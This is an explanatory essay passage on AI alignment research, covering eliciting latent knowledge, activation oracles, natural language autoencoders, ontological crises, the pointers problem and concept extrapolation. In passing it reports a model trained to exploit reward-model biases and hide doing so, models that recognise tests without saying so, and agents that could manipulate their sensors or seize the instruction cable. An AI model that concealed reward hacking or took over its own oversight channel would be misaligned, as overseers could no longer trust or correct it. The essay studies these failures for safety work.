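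The paradox depends partly on the demand for perfect safety. If each new label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 new labels were all correct would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Repeating the method also can't create information that was missing from the labels and the method's assumptions. But a reporter doesn't have to settle every strange case. It could answer "unclear" for the mirror-image dog, and the system could choose another plan for which the answer was clearly yes. The reporter would still have to recognise which cases were unclear, which may itself require some knowledge of human values. The argument is a good reason to distrust unlimited guarantees, but it gives little reason to think a reporter could never learn to spot a glass copy.

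A reporter that does read its answers from the predictor's internal state might still mistranslate that state into human concepts. Training requires only that the reporter's answers match people's, and several translations may achieve this. If side A faced the room in every training case, "the heavier load is on side A" would fit those cases perfectly as a translation of "the diamond is in the room". Once side B faced the room, a reporter using this translation would get every answer wrong.

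More varied data would expose this mistake, but a large network's activations can be interpreted in many other convenient ways. Any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation that uses only the whole numbers. A powerful reporter could use the predictor's activations in the same way. It would compute what people would say, then assign meanings to the activations that made it true. This reporter would technically be a translator, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator.

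A possible remedy is to train the reporter on explanations by interpretability researchers, who could also follow how the parts of a network develop during training. The reporter would then have to conform to the network's structure, but it would also learn the researchers' mistakes. The approach would require a much more complete understanding of large networks than anyone has.

Training might also find the right translation by default. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so reading off the result could be easier than simulating a person. Neural networks often generalise well because the world is regular, and if natural abstractions are common, the predictor may contain a concept close to "diamond". This is a reasonable hope for everyday objects. But most evidence of good generalisation comes from tasks in which people can check the answers, and in those tasks the direct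 translator and the human simulator would usually give the same answers.

### Reading answers from activations

Christiano and colleagues expected it to become increasingly unclear whether a language model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say. Early experiments suggested that models often contain information they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that found directions in latent space related to truth without labelled answers. Another early method uses a *linear probe*, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one property. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2024 study of "quirky" models in which such probes recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

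A probe answers only the question its designers built it to answer. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English, much like the reporter in the vault. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on a variety of tasks. The oracles worked in settings unlike their training, and they matched or outperformed the best earlier interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models. They could also recover information that a model had learned in additional training but that was absent from the text it was processing.

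Other tests revealed weaknesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had been given a secret word for a guessing game. Further training on these models' activations could leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.

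Two other approaches change the model itself. *Split Personality Training* adds an inner persona that can access the model's internal states, instead of using a separate reader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* varies the quality of oversight during training and includes that quality in the model's input, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This method still relies on generalisation, because no ideal evaluator is available during training.

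### Explanations that can rebuild the activations

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers people already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't need such questions. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation vector h in a short text, and the other, which has only the model's earlier layers, learns to turn the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the original vector. The researchers measure success by

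1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, so they first trained both copies on summaries written by another language model.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and shifted the model's activations to match. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

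They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The descriptions also indicated it in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, the researchers tested the measure by making prompts more realistic and, separately, by pushing the activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The measure generally moved in the expected direction, which is good evidence that it tracks something real, but this doesn't establish how confident the model was.

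In the hardest test, the model had been trained on text about a fabricated study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the descriptions could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, which successful auditors in earlier work had needed.

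The descriptions also contain many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. To test whether descriptions must be true to be useful for reconstruction, the researchers trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The first scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the second 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction also reduced the first system's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

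This resembles the problem of convenient interpretations, because the two copies can apparently share a use of words that differs from ordinary English. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the part of the summary about that word reached 0.67. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the exact wording is unlikely to hide the information. But a paraphrase preserves false claims, so this test can't rule out a code in which one false claim regularly stands for something true.

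### Tests with concepts that people already have

In all of these tests, the readers had to find something that people already have a concept for, such as a secret word, a planned rhyme, a suspicion of being tested or a bias towards chocolate. Researchers can hardly avoid this, because they need to know the right answer to score a reader's reply. The results show that current methods can sometimes find familiar concepts that a model does not express. In the vault example, this would mean detecting a trick that anyone would understand once someone pointed it out.

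Reconstruction scores don't require a known answer, but they are hard to interpret. At a score of 0.7, the description fails to account for 30% of the variation in the activations. Some of this variation could come from concepts that have no name in English, but it could also be noise or trivial detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for certain behaviour, even though other methods could detect it.

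Researchers could simulate a concept that humans lack by withholding a familiar one from the language model that explains another network's activations. For example, they could train the language model on text that never mentions magnetism or its effects, then have it explain the activations of a network that predicts how magnets move. The researchers would know what a good explanation should convey, but the language model would have no word for it. If people could recognise magnetism from its description, this would be evidence that translation can work across a real mismatch in concepts. If the model confidently described something else, the researchers would notice the failure, which they could not do with a concept that nobody has.

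## Keeping a goal when the system's picture of the world changes

Suppose designers define a system's goal in terms of its initial model of the world, and the system later replaces that model with a better one. The new model may contain nothing that the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis* and argues that the agent has to resolve it before it can make plans.

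### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond as an easy goal because, unlike happiness, it seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

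Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* describes programmers who try to build an agent when they know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as a basic item with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent's *utility function*, which gives a number to every outcome, counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms.

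Then experiments show that atoms have parts. If the agent adopts a model that consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, it has no basic atoms of type 6 left to count. If the programmers restricted it to models with basic atoms, it must find the simplest such model that explains the experiments. According to Arbital, this would probably be a gigantic computer, built of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do in our world.

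Letting the agent accept the new physics doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that atoms have parts, but its utility function counts no diamonds in any world where they do. Turning a tonne of graphite into diamond would be worth nothing to it in those worlds, so its choices would depend entirely on the remaining 0.1% of probability. As Arbital points out, it would behave exactly like an agent that gave the new physics no probability at all.

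The obvious repair is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. A person would do this without much thought, but Arbital reports no known general formula for it, and the redefinition also requires choosing which isotopes count. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons (carbon-12), but some have seven or eight, and all of them form the same bonds. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom in a natural diamond would count only when it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. The probability of that is 0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95, so the narrow and broad definitions agree on about 95% of the atoms in a natural diamond. A jeweller would not notice the difference, but an agent that maximised the narrow count would have a reason to take natural diamonds apart and rebuild them without the heavier atoms.

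For goals that matter more, such choices are moral ones. Arbital's example is whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, and biologists can agree that chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no recursive language. But choosing this definition also means deciding how much chimpanzees matter, which no measurement could settle.

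An agent would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A realistic agent would also use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. A discovery about nuclei could then leave the concept "diamond" in place on a higher level, which is probably how people cope. That makes the original story less alarming, but Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a formal theory of how to reason with such models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

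Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensors, since these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent might manipulate the signals it receives, which is the same danger as in the diamond vault.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. Both models have a finite number of states. The utility function U gives a number to each state of the old model, and a translation φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then the average

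U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

taken over all old states o.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

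To find φ, de Blanc adds a second translation, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and requires each model to simulate the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, moves one step to the right in that model and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as moving right in the new model. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, where T₀ and T₁ describe the effect of an action in the old and new models. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models must also predict similar observations. A program starts with random translations and improves them in small steps until no step reduces the total mismatch. The table shows the best φ from ten runs, with each column giving the probabilities for one new square.

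| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old 1 (left end)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 4 (right end)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new goal is worth 1 at the fifth square and 0 elsewhere, so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The translation preserves this goal because the agent can identify the ends of the corridor in both models. It would preserve a goal about the middle of the corridor less well. The third old square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the new corridor these are different squares, the third and the fourth. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third old square, the translated goal would be worth 1 on the fourth new square and about 0.5 on the third. The rule in effect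 measures from the nearest end. If the designers had wanted the agent two steps from the left end, perhaps because a machine stood there, it would go to the wrong place. The two models contain no information about what the designers wanted. Even the original goal could be read as standing three steps from the left end, since the right end was there in the old corridor. De Blanc mentions the new square that fits this reading, but thinks it stretches plausibility.

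De Blanc also observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the ends of the new corridor, but its middle square maps back to itself only 27.6% of the time.

The paper acknowledges that the program got stuck on several different translations, and that the method is too slow for large models and assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. The example also involves a very mild change of model, since both corridors are rows of squares, whereas a quantum model may contain nothing that resembles an atom.

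Colthurst (2013) raises two objections. The smaller one is that a discovery usually comes with its own translation between the old model and the new one. Special relativity changed which relative velocities are possible and also explained how to combine them. This is a good point about scientific theories, but a neural network can reorganise its model during training without stating any theory. The larger objection is that the translated utility function probably isn't the one the agent really wants. One reason to agree is that the translated function can't assign different values to states that the old model didn't distinguish. If the right end turned out to be two squares, one of them on fire, and φ mapped both to the old right end, the agent would rate them equally.

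### The pointers problem

An AI system needs a similar translation to serve a person whose model of the world differs from its own. Wentworth (2020) observes in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the raw data from their eyes and ears. They want even strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy.

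Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one, a genocide is quietly happening in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds, the person sees news pictures of mass graves and ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

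Asking better questions about what the person values would not fix this problem. Even if the system had a complete and correct formula for those values, with ten points for every happy human and one for every happy ghost, it would still have to determine what in its own model counts as a happy human, and its model contains no ghosts. (The ghost example is Wentworth's, but the numbers are invented.) If the system used the person's model instead, every term in the formula would have a meaning, but the system would make worse predictions and might spend its time making offerings to the dead. This differs from the case of Alice and the two shops, where the observer knew what a bakery was and had to work out whether she preferred it.

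People could rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the world, but they would have to predict what each action would do, and some actions may not fit their own model at all. Wentworth doubts, for example, that premodern people could have made sense of genetic engineering.

Some concepts do have a counterpart in the world. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree yields information about other trees, and Wentworth's later work on natural abstractions looks for conditions under which a concept must carry over. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives the translation an exact form in a simple case. The person and the AI system each describe a course of events ξ by a list of numbers, λ(ξ) for the person and λ̂(ξ) for the system. A translation is a linear map Ψ such that

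Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

If the person's values are a weighted sum of the numbers in λ(ξ), the system can calculate them from its own description. Such a map might even exist for ghosts, if believers judge a ghost's happiness by the offerings people make. The system could then calculate how happy a believer would think the ghosts were, but the map would not settle whether the system should give that happiness any weight.

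### Listing the possible readings and asking

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to that situation. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that an old concept may have one successor or several. The concept of energy before relativity has one clear successor, while the old idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

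Armstrong proposes that the system work out several goals that all fit its training, find where they conflict, and ask a person which one is right. Suppose it learned from photographs of smiling people with "happy" written across the image and unsmiling people with "sad". When it sees a smiling face marked "sad", it should recognise that its goal could concern either the face or the text.

In principle, there are far more than two readings. In Armstrong's example, images show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any single stroke of either digit would also be enough to classify the images. Unlabelled images that the system encounters later show which features can occur separately. If it sees many zeros above ones, it needs to distinguish the upper digit from the lower one, but it has no reason yet to distinguish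 the left half of a zero from the right half. This keeps the list of readings short, but the system can't request clarification about a difference it has never encountered or imagined.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the proposal in a video game where the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere. A standard agent ran past it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

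Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. The ACE algorithm compared what the agent saw there with what it had seen in training and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the right and getting the coin. A person could then choose between two images, one typical of each goal. The agent practised the chosen goal in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version had no person to choose for it and pursued the average of the two goals. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

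| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| **Random moves to the right** | 55.50% |
| **Standard agent** | 59.13% |
| **ACE, average of both goals** | 65.42% |
| **ACE, goal chosen by a person** | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as more than a fourfold improvement, because their agent beats a random agent by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent does so by only 3.6. The success rate rose by much less, from 59% to 72%, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper doesn't report how often an agent gets the coin if it trains on the new levels with the true reward, so it is hard to know how many of these misses come from a simple lack of skill. Extra practice in the new levels may also explain some of the gain. A standard agent that practised there with the goal of going right would have been a useful control. A person's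 answer added about six points, the difference between the two versions of ACE.

The experiment shows that a system can find the intended reading of a goal without new rewards, and that a single answer can then select it. The paper goes further and concludes that the general problem is solvable. But the experiment covered only one game, in which the goal had two readings, one of them correct, and a person could tell them apart at a glance. ACE is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

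A chemist could answer a question about carbon-13 in diamonds. The method is less reliable when the candidate goals differ in ways that people don't understand or that the examples don't show. If one goal were to prevent genocides and the other to prevent news of them, two sets of pictures from peaceful-looking countries wouldn't help anyone choose. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory proves concept extrapolation must work or must fail, and he considers this mainly a question for experiments.

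### How people keep their values

People often change their model of the world but rarely lose their goals when they do. For example, they still enjoyed warm rooms after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way.

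The rule works well when the old concept matches one thing in the new model, but it gives less guidance when the concept splits into several. Someone who valued "warmth" and had never distinguished the heat of a fire from the heat of a chilli pepper would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Consistency doesn't require anyone to follow the rule, either. As Arbital acknowledges, an agent that stopped caring about warmth when it learned about particles would be just as coherent as one that kept caring. Designers therefore can't rely on a system to adopt the rule merely because it reasons well.

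It is also debatable how far people keep their values. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people today would agree it was a success, but they judge it by the values that resulted. Many who endorsed the original sentence would have called the change a mistake. Human history is good evidence that values can survive a change of concepts without disaster, but it doesn't give designers a test they could apply in advance to distinguish keeping a goal from changing it.

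### Systems that learn their concepts from language

The agent that represented carbon as the number 6 had no other information about what its programmers meant. A language model has been trained on text about isotopes, jewellery and industrial drills, so it could probably work out that a diamond with some carbon-13 in it is still a diamond. For familiar concepts, this removes much of the original difficulty, because the model doesn't have to translate a goal written in terms of outdated physics with nothing else to indicate what it meant.

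A system may understand what people mean by "diamond" and still pursue something else. It is also hard to verify that the system has the human concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A student who can define a concept and pass the usual questions can probably apply it elsewhere, but a model that does equally well may fail in cases an examiner would not think to test.

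Language may not settle the new cases either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. People express only part of what they value, so the system has to predict the rest. This is difficult because human values depend heavily on context and don't seem to follow from a few principles. If future biologists built a creature halfway between an animal and a person, a language model could review everything ever written about personhood and still find no agreed answer.

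### Following instructions instead of a goal

A system might avoid the crisis if it had no permanent goal and did what people asked, one task at a time. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) acknowledges that its discussion assumes the system learns or receives people's values, which not every approach to alignment requires. Developers could also give the system a goal that people can change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it knew that updates sent through designated channels would never change the goal. Such an agent has no reason to resist corrections, so its developers could fix a bad translation of its goal after they noticed it.

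But instructions also depend on concepts. A system told to make diamonds still has to decide what counts as one, even if it forgets the order the next day. It also has to know whose instructions to follow. Arbital warns that if the system's definition of a programmer involves carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could make it lose track of its programmers along with the diamonds. Designers could instead define the programmers' instructions as whatever arrives through a certain cable. This definition would survive any change in the system's model of physics, but it would have the same weakness as goals defined by sensors, because anyone who controlled the cable, including the system itself, could give the orders.

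Correcting a system also depends on people noticing the error. If a system making diamonds left out carbon-13, its owner could find out by testing the first batch and change the instruction. But if a system had learned to keep genocides out of the news, the people who could correct it would see nothing wrong.
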